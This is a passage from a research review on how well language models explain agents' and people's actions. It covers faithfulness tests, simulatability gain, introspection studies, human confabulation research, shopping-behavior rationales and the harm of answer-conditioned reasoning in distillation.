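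Gross and Spieker asked three language models about facts like these in seven environments, including a slippery grid, a river-crossing puzzle, a stock-trading task and a factory schedule. The questions included which action was best or worst, which of two states was safer, and whether a set of states contained a dead end. Where possible, the researchers chose states likely to be difficult. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3.5, a reasoning model, averaged 0.85, Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.70, and random answers averaged 0.51. Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, scored 0.43, although it did about as well as random answers when the researchers chose the states at random.

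Scores varied widely between tasks. Qwen3.5 scored 0.99 on the river crossing with the wolf, the goat and the cabbage, a puzzle whose solution is widely available online, but only 0.59 on the factory schedule, where random answers scored 0.53. A narrator could write fluent explanations for both tasks, but only its explanations of the river crossing would deserve trust.

Gross and Spieker argue that a model that fails these questions cannot give faithful explanations of any policy in the environment. This holds for explanations that appeal to safety or to the best chance of success, but it is less convincing for "the agent always walks the same route", which can be true whether or not the model can identify the best action. A model that can identify the best action may also wrongly treat that action as the agent's goal, as GPT-4 often did with the agents that explored first.

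The same software can analyze a particular policy, not only the best possible one, so it could check a claim such as "by continuing like this, the agent will probably fall into the hole". Checking whether the agent moved right *because of* some feature of the situation would still require a counterfactual test.

### Explaining an action without seeing it

In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) hide the action from the model that writes the explanation and reward that model when a reader can infer the action from the text.

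One of their actors is a trained policy for combat in the video game *StarCraft II*. The narrator sees four consecutive steps with the last action missing, and writes an analysis of what the unit is doing. A second language model reads the situation and the analysis and assigns a probability to each possible action. The narrator's reward rises with the probability of the action that the policy really took. Each sentence also earns a reward of its own:

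*r*ₖ = *p*(*a* | *c*, first *k* sentences) − *p*(*a* | *c*, first *k* − 1 sentences)

where *c* is the situation and *a* the true action. Adding up the rewards cancels all the intermediate terms and leaves *p*(*a* | *c*, whole text) − *p*(*a* | *c*), the amount by which the whole explanation raised the probability of the true action. If the narrator had seen the action, it could have collected nearly all of this in one sentence by announcing it.

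The reader's probabilities are noisy, so the researchers trained another model to produce smoother rewards from them. When the narrator trained on these rewards, GPT-4o could infer the true *StarCraft* action from 76.4 percent of the explanations, compared with 64.0 percent when the narrator trained on the raw probabilities and 58.2 percent when it only imitated example explanations. OpenAI's o3-mini, without training on the task, reached 45.5 percent. Deleting direct mentions of the action from the explanations lowered the best result only to 74.3 percent, so the narrator was mostly doing more than naming its guess.

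This is a harder test than action-conditioned writing because the narrator has to guess the action, but the reward depends only on whether the reader infers the right action. If the policy moves east for some other reason, "It moves east to join its allies" still gets the same reward as the true explanation. When the narrator predicts the wrong action, it explains a move the actor never made, so a developer would need to filter the output before using it as training data.

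The main comparison also has no baseline in which GPT-4o guesses the action from the situation alone, so some of the 76.4 percent may be actions that GPT-4o could have guessed without an explanation.

Yang and colleagues ran similar tests on multiple-choice questions in law, medicine, accounting, psychology and mathematics, with accuracies of 77 to 80 percent. The "decision" in these tests is the correct answer, and the narrator must reason toward it without stating it. A narrator can do well by solving the problem, so the results are weak evidence of how well it can explain a particular model's choice.

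### Simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) include the missing baseline in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and ask the reader about a *new* situation. They study language models that explain their own answers, but their measure also works when someone else writes the explanation.

In one task, a model reads a patient's description, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the description and the answer, then predicts the first model's answer for another patient who differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. A faithful explanation should reveal which features mattered and so make the second prediction more accurate.

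The improvement in accuracy is the *simulatability gain*. Since a predictor that is already 95 percent accurate has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues divide by the largest improvement possible, which gives the *normalized simulatability gain*:

NSG = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without)

For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.50 percent of the time without explanations and 82.05 percent with them. The NSG is therefore

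(0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750 ≈ 0.347

In 1,000 predictions, the number of mistakes would fall from 275 to about 180. An NSG of 1 would mean that explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative value means that they made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. The second case in each pair came from real data wherever possible, because invented changes can produce patients whose details make no medical sense. Averaged over five predictors, the NSG was positive for every model and ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent.

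Some of this gain may have little to do with learning the model's reasons. Without explanations, the predictors too often expected the model to change its answer. Qwen3-32B made this mistake in 39 percent of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations lowered the rate to 20 percent. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that explanations correct the predictors' errors. But almost any convincing defense of the first answer might persuade a predictor that the model would keep it. The two strongest predictors made the mistake less often even without explanations, and explanations improved their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

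Some explanations also mislead, even though the average is positive. For 6 to 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. In one dilemma, a car kills four men if it stays on course and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 stayed on course and explained that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal. With the men and women swapped, it swerved. On the moral dilemmas, the average NSG was only 6 percent, and for Gemma 3 12B it was −30 percent.

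Random variation in the models' answers does not account for most of the errors. A predictor that always chose Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8 percent, more than twice the 35.6 percent that the model's explanations achieved.

### Borrowing an explanation from another model

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. If GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both expected an employee to quit, for example, the predictor read Claude's explanation and had to predict GPT-5.2's next answer. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of the NSG that remains:

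| Model family | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with a borrowed one | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a narrator, because a model with no access to the actor's reasoning can supply about nine-tenths of the predictive value of the actor's own explanation. The reason is probably that large language models learn from similar text and so give similar weight to factors such as chest pain or a low salary. One model's reasons are then a decent guess at another's, much as people marked roughly the right words in Brandl and Eberle's study. Most of an explanation's NSG therefore does not prove that the model introspected, since another model's explanation can achieve it too.

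Still, the borrowed explanations did worse in all five families, and the difference was statistically significant each time. The employee case shows what they can miss. GPT-5.2 emphasized that the employee had joined only recently, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. In the second case, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer, and the two models disagreed. All five predictors were right when they read the model's own explanation and wrong when they read the other model's. An average over thousands of easy cases gives little weight to such differences, but a developer needs to know about them when two policies have agreed so far but may disagree on the next case.

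The experiment differs somewhat from narration, because the other model was explaining its *own* answer and had not studied the actor's behavior. The test supports a narrower claim than Mayne and colleagues' conclusion that self-explanations contain information nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs, since the other model had only a single matching answer as evidence. A narrator that had read a thousand of GPT-5.2's earlier decisions might have detected how much weight GPT-5.2 gives to time at the company.

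### Do models have privileged access to their own reasons?

Mayne and colleagues take the remaining gap of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points as evidence for privileged access. The gap could have a more mundane source, because many models write private reasoning before they answer and can consult it when they explain themselves. But this cannot explain the whole gap, because the Gemma 3 models write no such reasoning and still had an advantage of 1.7 points. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 also had a higher NSG with its own explanations (31.6 percent) than with Claude Sonnet 4.5's (22.7 percent).

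Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, look for privileged access by training the explainers. They measure facts about a target model with interpretability methods, techniques for examining or changing a network's internal workings. They then train several models to state these facts and see which learns best.

Their experiment on hints is the closest to explaining a choice. The target model, Qwen3-8B, answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a line such as "Hint: A". The explainer had to say whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what. The researchers checked this by deleting the hint and running Qwen again. After training, Qwen was fully correct about itself 83.4 percent of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B, given the same training, was fully correct about Qwen 58.1 percent of the time. In another experiment,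 the researchers replaced part of Qwen's internal activity while it completed a sentence, and asked each model how the completion would change. Qwen was right in 64.0 percent of cases and Llama in 54.1 percent.

These gaps are much larger than Mayne and colleagues', but Qwen did very badly before training, scoring 8.9 percent on the hints and 5.0 percent on the changed activity. It said its answer would change without the hint in only 8.6 percent of cases, although the researchers had designed the hint prompt so that about half of the answers would change.

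Li and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether models can observe their own workings. Skeptics think models are just very good at learning, from the outside, which outputs go with which inputs. Several differences in design could lead one study to find that models have privileged access to their own workings and another to find that they have none. Some of those differences are visible in these results.

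The most obvious difference between the studies is training. If Li and colleagues had tested only models without special training, their results would have suggested that Qwen knows almost nothing about why it answers as it does. Mayne and colleagues found an advantage without special training, but they asked models for an ordinary explanation of an answer, which is a more familiar request for a chat model than saying what would happen without a hint.

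The choice of outsider matters just as much. Li and colleagues also trained models to describe what individual patterns of activity inside Llama-3.1-8B represent. A language model judged how well each description matched a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Explainer | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version tuned to follow instructions | 77.1 |
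| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 63.9 or 74.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, a model from another company | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 |

On this measure, the target had no advantage over its two closest relatives but a clear advantage over Qwen, so a study's conclusion would depend on which models it used for comparison. On two other tests, the target did slightly better than the instruction-tuned version and about as well as the earlier version.

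Part of what looks like self-knowledge in this task may be compatibility between the explainer and the target. The explainer receives a list of numbers taken directly from inside the target, and a model can read its own number format without a converter. Llama-3.1-70B uses longer lists than the target, so it needed an added component to convert the target's lists into its format. The 70B model scored 63.9 when this component started from random values and 74.1 when the researchers first trained the component to match the two models' activity. Li and colleagues also find that explainers do better the more their internal activity resembles the target's.

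In the hint experiment, where the explainer works from text, Qwen can use a different shortcut. It can get the answer right by working out what it would say to the question without the hint, which requires running much the same computation again. Llama would have to learn where Qwen's knowledge of law or medicine differs from its own. Qwen has "privileged access" if the term includes being able to repeat one's own computation, but the experiment does not establish that Qwen can observe how a past decision came about, which a stricter definition would require.

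Differences in sample size could also produce conflicting results. Mayne and colleagues found advantages of 2 to 4 points, with margins of error of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 points. With a tenth as many cases, the margins would be about three times as wide, enough to hide the advantage for the Gemma and Gemini families.

On either view of introspection, a narrator of someone else's behavior has less to work with than the actor, because it usually doesn't receive the actor's internal activity and cannot rerun the actor's computation. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a developer who wants the missing reasoning of a particular language model might do best with a closely related model as narrator. But their related models were reading the target's internal activity, so the results don't show that a related model would also do better with only a list of actions.

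## How well do model-written reasons match people's reasons?

Zhang and colleagues could check GPT-4's explanations of the rescue agents against rules that a programmer had written. Shoppers have no such rules, so the obvious check is to ask them why they acted as they did. But people may also reconstruct their reasons afterward from the situation and the action, much as a language model does when it explains someone else's actions.

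### Do people know why they chose?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often cannot tell what influenced them. In a supposed consumer survey, they asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

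In another experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorizing the pairs doubled how often students gave the related answer (here, Tide), from 10 to 20 percent. The students gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide" and almost never mentioned the word pairs, although they remembered them.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people give reasons for a choice, they judge what would plausibly cause such a choice, using theories they share with others in their culture, rather than remembering how they decided. An observer with the same theories should then give much the same reasons.

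Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows. Participants read a long application for a job as a crisis counselor, in versions that differed in five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee during the interview. They rated her on four qualities and reported how each detail had affected each rating. Comparing the versions gave the details' actual effects. A separate group of observers never saw the application and only guessed how such details would influence them. The correlations were:

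| Quality rated | Participants' reports with actual effects | Participants' reports with observers' guesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants were right about what had shaped their ratings of intelligence, but the observers did just as well (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting a report as self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Mayne and colleagues used similar logic when they replaced a model's explanations with another model's.

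A model explaining someone's actions is in roughly the same position as the observers. If it has learned the same theories, its reasons could closely match the ones people give for their own actions, and both could be wrong.

The table is weaker evidence than it looks because each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, and averages can hide what individuals know about themselves. Critics who reanalyzed the data objected to the statistical tests and concluded that participants had some access to their own reasoning.

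Nisbett and Wilson raise several problems with their own studies. The influence they varied may have been only one cause among several, so a student who mentioned their mother's detergent may have been naming a more important one. Shoppers may have denied that position affected their choice to avoid looking silly. The questions also came seconds or minutes after the choice, so people might still be able to report accurately under other conditions, for instance if interrupted mid-decision and told to pay attention to their thinking.

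*Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article on the stocking case, objects that the experiment tests the wrong kind of knowledge. People can observe their own decision process without knowing what caused its outcome. A shopper might accurately report having compared the pairs one by one and settled on the last, without realizing that the order led to that choice.

Even on Nisbett and Wilson's account, people know things that observers don't, including what they were paying attention to and what they intended. For example, a shopper knows that the stockings are a present for an aunt. A click log probably doesn't show this, so the shopper's own report can be much better than a narrator's.

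### Choice blindness

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that no research program had continued Nisbett and Wilson's work, despite its fame. They had developed an experiment that could detect when an individual gave a false reason, whereas the earlier studies had mostly compared groups.

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the face they found more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph of the other woman, then asked why the participant had chosen her. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26 percent when counting those they identified in interviews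 afterwards. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more swaps than people with two or five seconds, but making the two faces less similar did not increase detection.

Some of the reasons participants gave referred to a feature that only the wrong woman had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde, so those reasons cannot have produced the choice. Sometimes participants still gave their original reason after the swap, such as praising a smile when the woman in the new photograph looked solemn. Many reasons were too general to distinguish the two faces.

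Raters who did not know which photographs the experimenter had swapped found no difference in certainty, detail or emotion between the reasons people gave for swapped and unswapped choices. This suggests that a filter that selects rationales by how confident or specific they sound may not remove invented ones.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swap but were too embarrassed to say so. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84 percent said they would have spotted such a trick. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, later experiments found the effect even after taking attention, engagement and social pressure into account.

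A more serious objection is that the trick shows people inventing reasons only for choices they did not make. They may not invent reasons for their real choices, when they are holding the photograph they remember choosing. The results of Johansson and colleagues do not establish that confabulation is the norm, a radical view that they mention. The similarity between the two sets of reasons shows only that nobody can tell from the wording which ones are true.

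Choosing between strangers' faces may also be a poor model for shopping. Someone comparing pressure washers can look at prices and ratings, and may remember which of them mattered. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied choices of this kind, between options that differ in several attributes, such as rental homes. In five studies, they used people's choices to infer how those people had decided, then compared this with what the people reported. Morris presents the paper as a challenge to the classic view that people have little insight into their decisions.

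It seems reasonable to treat a person's report of their reason as evidence, but not as proof. Reports made during or soon after the action should be better evidence, because Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes. That favors think-aloud speech, like the *Frogger* players' commentary, over a questionnaire the next day.

### Claude's reasons for Amazon customers

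Lu and colleagues used think-aloud speech only as examples for Claude. To see whether Claude's reasons helped, they fine-tuned six small models with and without them. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the customer's next action exactly, down to the button or the search words. They also measured how well each model predicted whether a session would end in a purchase, using F1, a score that is high only when a model finds most cases of an outcome and raises few false alarms. All figures are percentages:

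| Student | Next action, without reasons | Next action, with reasons | Outcome F1, without reasons | Outcome F1, with reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.67 | 17.26 | 26.92 | 33.86 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.53 | 11.88 | 22.88 | 28.52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.03 | 16.06 | 5.67 | 27.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.17 | 15.84 | 17.99 | 30.12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.31 | 15.77 | 4.73 | 33.99 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.13 | 7.53 | 10.44 | 15.08 |

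The reasons improved outcome prediction for every model but lowered next-action accuracy for two of the six. The best model gained only 0.59 points on next actions. When Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B on the *OPeRA* data, accuracy rose from 32.04 to 35.14 percent.

The gains in predicting outcomes may be partly an artifact. During testing, the student models that used reasons received Claude's reasons for the earlier steps of the session. Claude's prompt contained a customer's shopping journey and instructions to give a reason for each action in it, so Claude may have known how the session ended when it explained the first click. If so, its early reasons could hint at the ending, which would give these students information that the students without reasons lacked.

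There are also reasons to doubt that Claude understands these customers well. Without fine-tuning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly predicted 9.72 percent of next actions. This is weak evidence on its own, because an exact click is hard to predict even for someone who knows what the customer wants. But Claude's errors were also systematic. It tended to predict more shopping or a purchase when the real customer closed the window. It also predicted the use of filters too often, whereas customers searched more than seven times as often as they filtered.

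One customer searched for "tee conector" and then for "tee connector". The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B predicted the corrected search, but Claude predicted a click on a product. If Claude had been explaining the customer's actions instead, it would have seen the second search and could easily have explained it as fixing a typo. When the record doesn't make the reason clear, though, Claude may well rely on its idea of a customer who is there to buy, as GPT-4 relied on its idea of a rescuer.

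Claude also worked from a simplified text version of each page, without the product photographs, so it could not detect when someone clicked on a shirt because it looked good in the picture.

Lu and colleagues write that it is unclear how well Claude's rationales align with human reasoning. They wanted reasoning that improves predictions, which they distinguish from reasoning that models how a person thinks. For uses that need the second kind, such as simulated interviews, they recommend training on real think-aloud data.

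### Rewarding a confident reason

*Shop-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a larger collection of the same kind of data, with 52,137 sessions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet again wrote the reasons, and the prompt again specified the reason for leaving. The team fine-tuned a student model on this text, then switched to reinforcement learning, in which the student wrote its own reasons and actions and received rewards for good ones.

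Rewarding actions is straightforward, because the log contains what the customer did. For the reasons, Zhang and colleagues rewarded the student's own certainty:

*s*(*r* | *q*) = (1 / *N*|*V*|) Σⱼ Σᵢ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ · |*V*|)

Here *q* is the session so far, *N* is the number of tokens in the rationale *r*, |*V*| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that the student assigns to token *i* at position *j*. The score is zero if the student gives every token the same probability, and it rises as the probability becomes concentrated on fewer tokens. The formula doesn't include the customer's actual reasons, so "I want something cheaper" earns the same reward whether or not the customer was worried about the price.

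Zhang and colleagues chose this reward partly because shoppers' reports may leave out unconscious influences. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments support that concern, but a student model can be just as confident in a confabulated reason as in an accurate one.

The full method raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 16.76 percent after fine-tuning to 27.72 percent. Most of this came from predicting when customers would leave:

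| Customer's action | Test cases | Correct after fine-tuning | Correct after Shop-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Click | 690 | 4.93% | 7.39% |
| Search | 677 | 3.84% | 7.53% |
| Leave | 512 | 49.80% | 81.84% |

These figures imply about 206 more correct predictions, of which about 164, or four-fifths, were predictions of exits. A model one-sixth the size reached the same overall accuracy by predicting 97 percent of exits correctly and doing badly on most other actions. Exiting was also the only action for which the prompt had specified the reason.

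The certainty reward contributed little. Without it, accuracy was still 26.93 percent, and the model was slightly better at predicting the general type of action. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with a version that wrote no reasons, so the improvement is not evidence that the reasons helped.

### Asking the shoppers

*OPeRA*, the dataset that Wang and colleagues collected with pop-up questions, does contain reasons from the people who clicked. The team asked four models, without any fine-tuning, to predict a shopper's next action from the session so far, including any reasons the shopper had already given. They then removed the shopper's personal profile from the prompt, and finally removed the reasons as well. Both columns for each measure below leave out the profile, so the difference between them is due to the reasons. All figures are again percentages:

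| Model | Next action, with reasons | Next action, without reasons | Outcome F1, with reasons | Outcome F1, without reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.06 | 21.28 | 58.47 | 51.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.52 | 15.74 | 48.86 | 47.92 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.75 | 10.08 | 43.10 | 43.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.31 | 8.76 | 33.21 | 34.19 |

When the reasons were removed, two models got worse at predicting next actions and two got slightly better. The largest change was about seven of 902 predictions. GPT-4.1 lost 7 points on outcomes, but the test set had only 90 sessions. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they write that removing the reasons "consistently leads to performance degradation" across most models and measures.

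The experiment could hardly have found a large effect because there were so few reasons to remove. At least 320 of the 527 sessions in the cleaned dataset have none, so the two prompts are identical for those sessions. Real reasons might be much more useful if shoppers supplied one at every step.

The main results in all three shopping studies measure how well models predict shoppers' actions. They show that adding model-written reasons can improve prediction, but not whether those reasons match the shoppers' own.

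*OPeRA* would allow a small direct test. A narrator could write a reason for each click that a shopper had explained, without seeing the explanation, and judges could rate how well the two agree. About a fifth of the clicks in the cleaned data are on reviews, and "I want to know what other buyers thought" would fit nearly all of them. As a baseline, judges could also compare the narrator's reason with one from a different shopper who made the same kind of click. If the scores were about equal, the narrator's reasons would describe why people generally read reviews without identifying this shopper's own reason.

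Jin and colleagues made a similar comparison for chat messages, but without that baseline. The models did not do well enough on those messages for us to assume that a narrator would explain shoppers' actions well.

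## What does a student learn from reasoning written with the answer in view?

A narrator's reasons might be good training text even if they are poor evidence of what a shopper was thinking. This is easiest to test on problems with known answers, such as math problems. The narrator explains a correct answer instead of a recorded action, and the researcher checks how many new problems the student can solve after training on the explanations.

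### STaR

In 2022, few datasets contained written reasoning that a model could train on. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write its own:

1. The model reads a few worked examples, then writes a rationale and an answer for every question in a dataset.
2. The researchers keep the rationales that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, they give it the correct answer as a hint and ask for a new rationale.
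4. They delete the hints, fine-tune the original model on all the rationales they kept, and repeat the process with the improved model.

Without the third step, the model would never train on a problem it could not already solve. In one example prompt, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct. According to the rationale, the answer should be a place for groceries before checkout, and a grocery cart makes the most sense. It includes no argument against the fruit basket, which was also an option.

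The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, it scored 60.0 percent after training on answers alone, 68.8 percent after STaR without hints and 72.5 percent after STaR with hints. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the scores were 5.8, 10.1 and 10.7 percent, in the same order. Hints helped most with addition, where one round of training raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1 percent to 32 percent.

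These comparisons don't isolate the effect of seeing the answer, because the hints also added harder questions to the training data. On GSM8K they hardly tested that effect, since only 0.5 percent of the training problems had a rationale written from a hint.

### The mismatch

Let *x* be a question, *y* its correct answer and *r* a rationale. A model given only the question draws its rationale from P(*r* | *x*). A model also given the answer draws from P(*r* | *x*, *y*), which Zelikman and colleagues suggest may be a better distribution to search for good rationales. But a student trained on rationales from P(*r* | *x*, *y*) has to write its own from *x* alone when it is used.

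Suppose a problem asks which positive whole number, multiplied by the next one up, gives 156. Someone solving it might reason that the number must be a little below the square root of 156, which is about 12.5, and so try 12. A narrator given the answer can write "Try 12. 12 × 13 = 156, so the answer is 12." This rationale is true, but it leaves out how to choose 12. A student that learns to write this way will begin its next solution with "Try" and have no way to choose the number that follows.

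The notation hides a complication. By Bayes' rule,

P(*r* | *x*, *y*) = P(*r* | *x*) · P(*y* | *x*, *r*) / P(*y* | *x*)

A narrator that followed this formula exactly would write what an unaided solver writes when it gets the right answer. A developer can get such text without revealing the answer by letting the model attempt each problem several times and keeping the successful attempts. If the developer instead puts the answer in the prompt, the model may write like someone justifying a conclusion rather than like a successful solver.

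Zelikman and colleagues tried replacing hints with more attempts, sampled more randomly, but this made their models worse. Many of the extra correct answers came from faulty reasoning. Current models solve far more problems without hints than GPT-J did, so extra sampling is a more practical alternative now.

### The same problems with and without the answer

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the two procedures directly. The researchers had Qwen3-8B write reasoning for the same 935 mathematics problems under two prompts, one with only the problem and one that also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. From both sets, they kept only reasoning that ended in the correct answer. They then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B in the same way, one on each set,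 and tested both on new problems without the answers.

These are the students' scores, in percent, averaged over three training runs:

| Test | Trained on reasoning written without the answer | Trained on reasoning written with the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (grade school) | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Minerva (graduate-level science and mathematics) | 48.7 | 38.5 |
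| AIME 2024–2025 (harder competition problems) | 71.7 | 44.4 |

Qwen3-8B scored 95.2 on MATH-500 before this training. The first student therefore stayed at that level, while the second lost ability it already had. The two students scored the same on the easiest problems, but on the second-hardest level the first scored 95.6 and the second 74.2.

The usual quality check cannot detect the problem, because every rationale in both sets ends in the correct answer.

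The second student may have done worse because it learned to think too little, since reasoning written with the answer in view was about 5,800 characters shorter on average. To test this, Lee and colleagues cut each piece of reasoning written without the answer to the length of its counterpart, kept the correct answer at the end, and trained another student on the result. That student scored 95.0, so length does not explain the loss.

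The student trained on the shorter reasoning wrote longer solutions in the test, averaging about 17,900 characters against 13,900. On 7.4 percent of MATH-500 problems it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens before giving an answer, compared with 0.4 percent for the other student. Where both students reached an answer, the one trained on shorter reasoning was still 9.5 points less accurate. This fits the account of the mismatch given above, since that student had trained on many solutions by a narrator that never had to find the answer, but had to find answers itself in the test.

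### What does the damage?

Lee and colleagues measured the share of rationales that state the correct answer within the first 20 percent of the reasoning, as a sign that the narrator had worked backward. This share was 47.4 percent when the narrator saw the answer and 26.6 percent when it did not. The second figure is well above zero, perhaps because a solver sometimes finds the answer quickly and spends the rest of the text checking it.

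The students picked up the habit of giving the answer early. In their own MATH-500 solutions, the answer appeared in the first fifth 48.7 percent of the time after training on answer-conditioned reasoning, compared with 36.5 percent after training on reasoning written without the answer in view. Some of this gap arises because a fifth of a longer solution covers more text. When the comparison uses a fixed number of characters and only problems that all the models solved, the gap shrinks to between 2 and 4 percentage points.

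To find out whether early answers do the harm, the researchers divided the answer-conditioned rationales into 438 that stated the answer early and 497 that did not, and trained a separate student on each group. The two groups might contain different kinds of problems, so they also trained students on the reasoning written *without* the answer for the same two sets of problems. The MATH-500 scores from one run were:

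| Problems | Reasoning written without the answer | Reasoning written with the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 438 where the answer-conditioned rationale states the answer early | 94.0 | 64.2 |
| The other 497 | 94.8 | 86.2 |

The first column shows that the problems themselves made almost no difference. Early answers lowered the student's score by 29.8 points, and the remaining answer-conditioned rationales lowered it by 8.6. In two further runs, the gap between the two answer-conditioned students was 13 and 18 points instead of 22.

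Lee and colleagues then deleted the first line that stated the answer in each of the 438 rationales, about 1.4 percent of a typical rationale. A student trained on what was left scored 88.8 instead of 64.2, even though the narrator had also written the remaining text with the answer in view. Most of the harm apparently came from teaching the student to state an answer before deriving it.

The wording of the request matters too. In another comparison, the narrator always saw the answer, and only its instructions changed:

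| Instruction | Student's MATH-500 score |
| --- | --- |
| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 78.9 |
| Derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end | 90.7 |
| Two more neutral instructions | 93.7 and 94.3 |

Telling the narrator to derive the answer first recovered nearly three-quarters of the loss, and the neutral instructions recovered more than 90 percent. Seeing the answer therefore does little harm by itself, and most of the harm comes from the instruction to argue toward it. This is a problem for narrations of behavior, because "explain why the shopper clicked this" is much closer to the most harmful instruction than to the neutral ones.

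In *self-distillation*, a model that sees the solution teaches a copy of itself that does not. Research on this method suggests that reasoning can also lose expressions of doubt and exploration of alternatives. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that a model with the solution in view expresses less uncertainty, and that a prompt asking it to work from scratch and include its doubts partly reverses this. In *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026), students that imitated such a teacher still carried out individual steps about as well as before, but wrote less and explored fewer possibilities.

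If imitating a teacher that knows the solution harms the student, one could instead train the student to differ from that teacher. *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* reports that this briefly lifted the student above its starting level, but the student then became wordy and stopped reasoning well. *On Repulsive and Attractive Teachers* (2026) reports more success with Qwen3-4B in the mode where it normally answers without thinking at length. Pushing the student away from the teacher in this mode brought out reasoning that the model was already capable of.

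### Other models, code and multiple choice

Lee and colleagues repeated their main comparison on seven more models, and answer-conditioned reasoning produced the worse student every time, by 1.2 to 29.8 points. The gap was largest for models whose tendency to state the answer early increased most when they could see it (*r* = 0.96). A developer can measure this tendency before training anything. From the earlier models, the researchers predicted a loss of 17.4 points for NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron-8B and then observed 17.6. Their prediction for Qwen3-1.7B was less accurate, since they predicted 24.4 points and observed 29.8. The relationship is useful as a warning sign, but eight models are too few to establish it precisely.

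Training on reasoning written without the answer can also hurt a student. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score fell from 77.8 to 65.8 after training on its own reasoning of this kind, and to 64.6 when it was trained instead on reasoning written with the answer in view. Nearly all of the drop came from the fine-tuning itself, whether or not the writer had seen the answer.

In these comparisons, each model learned from its own writing. The narrator of someone's behavior is usually a different model from the student, but the effect also appeared across model families. A Qwen3-8B student scored 94.0 after learning from reasoning that Llama-Nemotron wrote without seeing the answer, and 79.2 when Llama-Nemotron had seen it. With GLM-Z1-9B as the narrator, the scores were 93.0 and 82.8. Results were erratic for a smaller Qwen student that learned from Qwen3-8B's reasoning, which lost 16.8 points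 in one run, 4.0 in another and none in a third.

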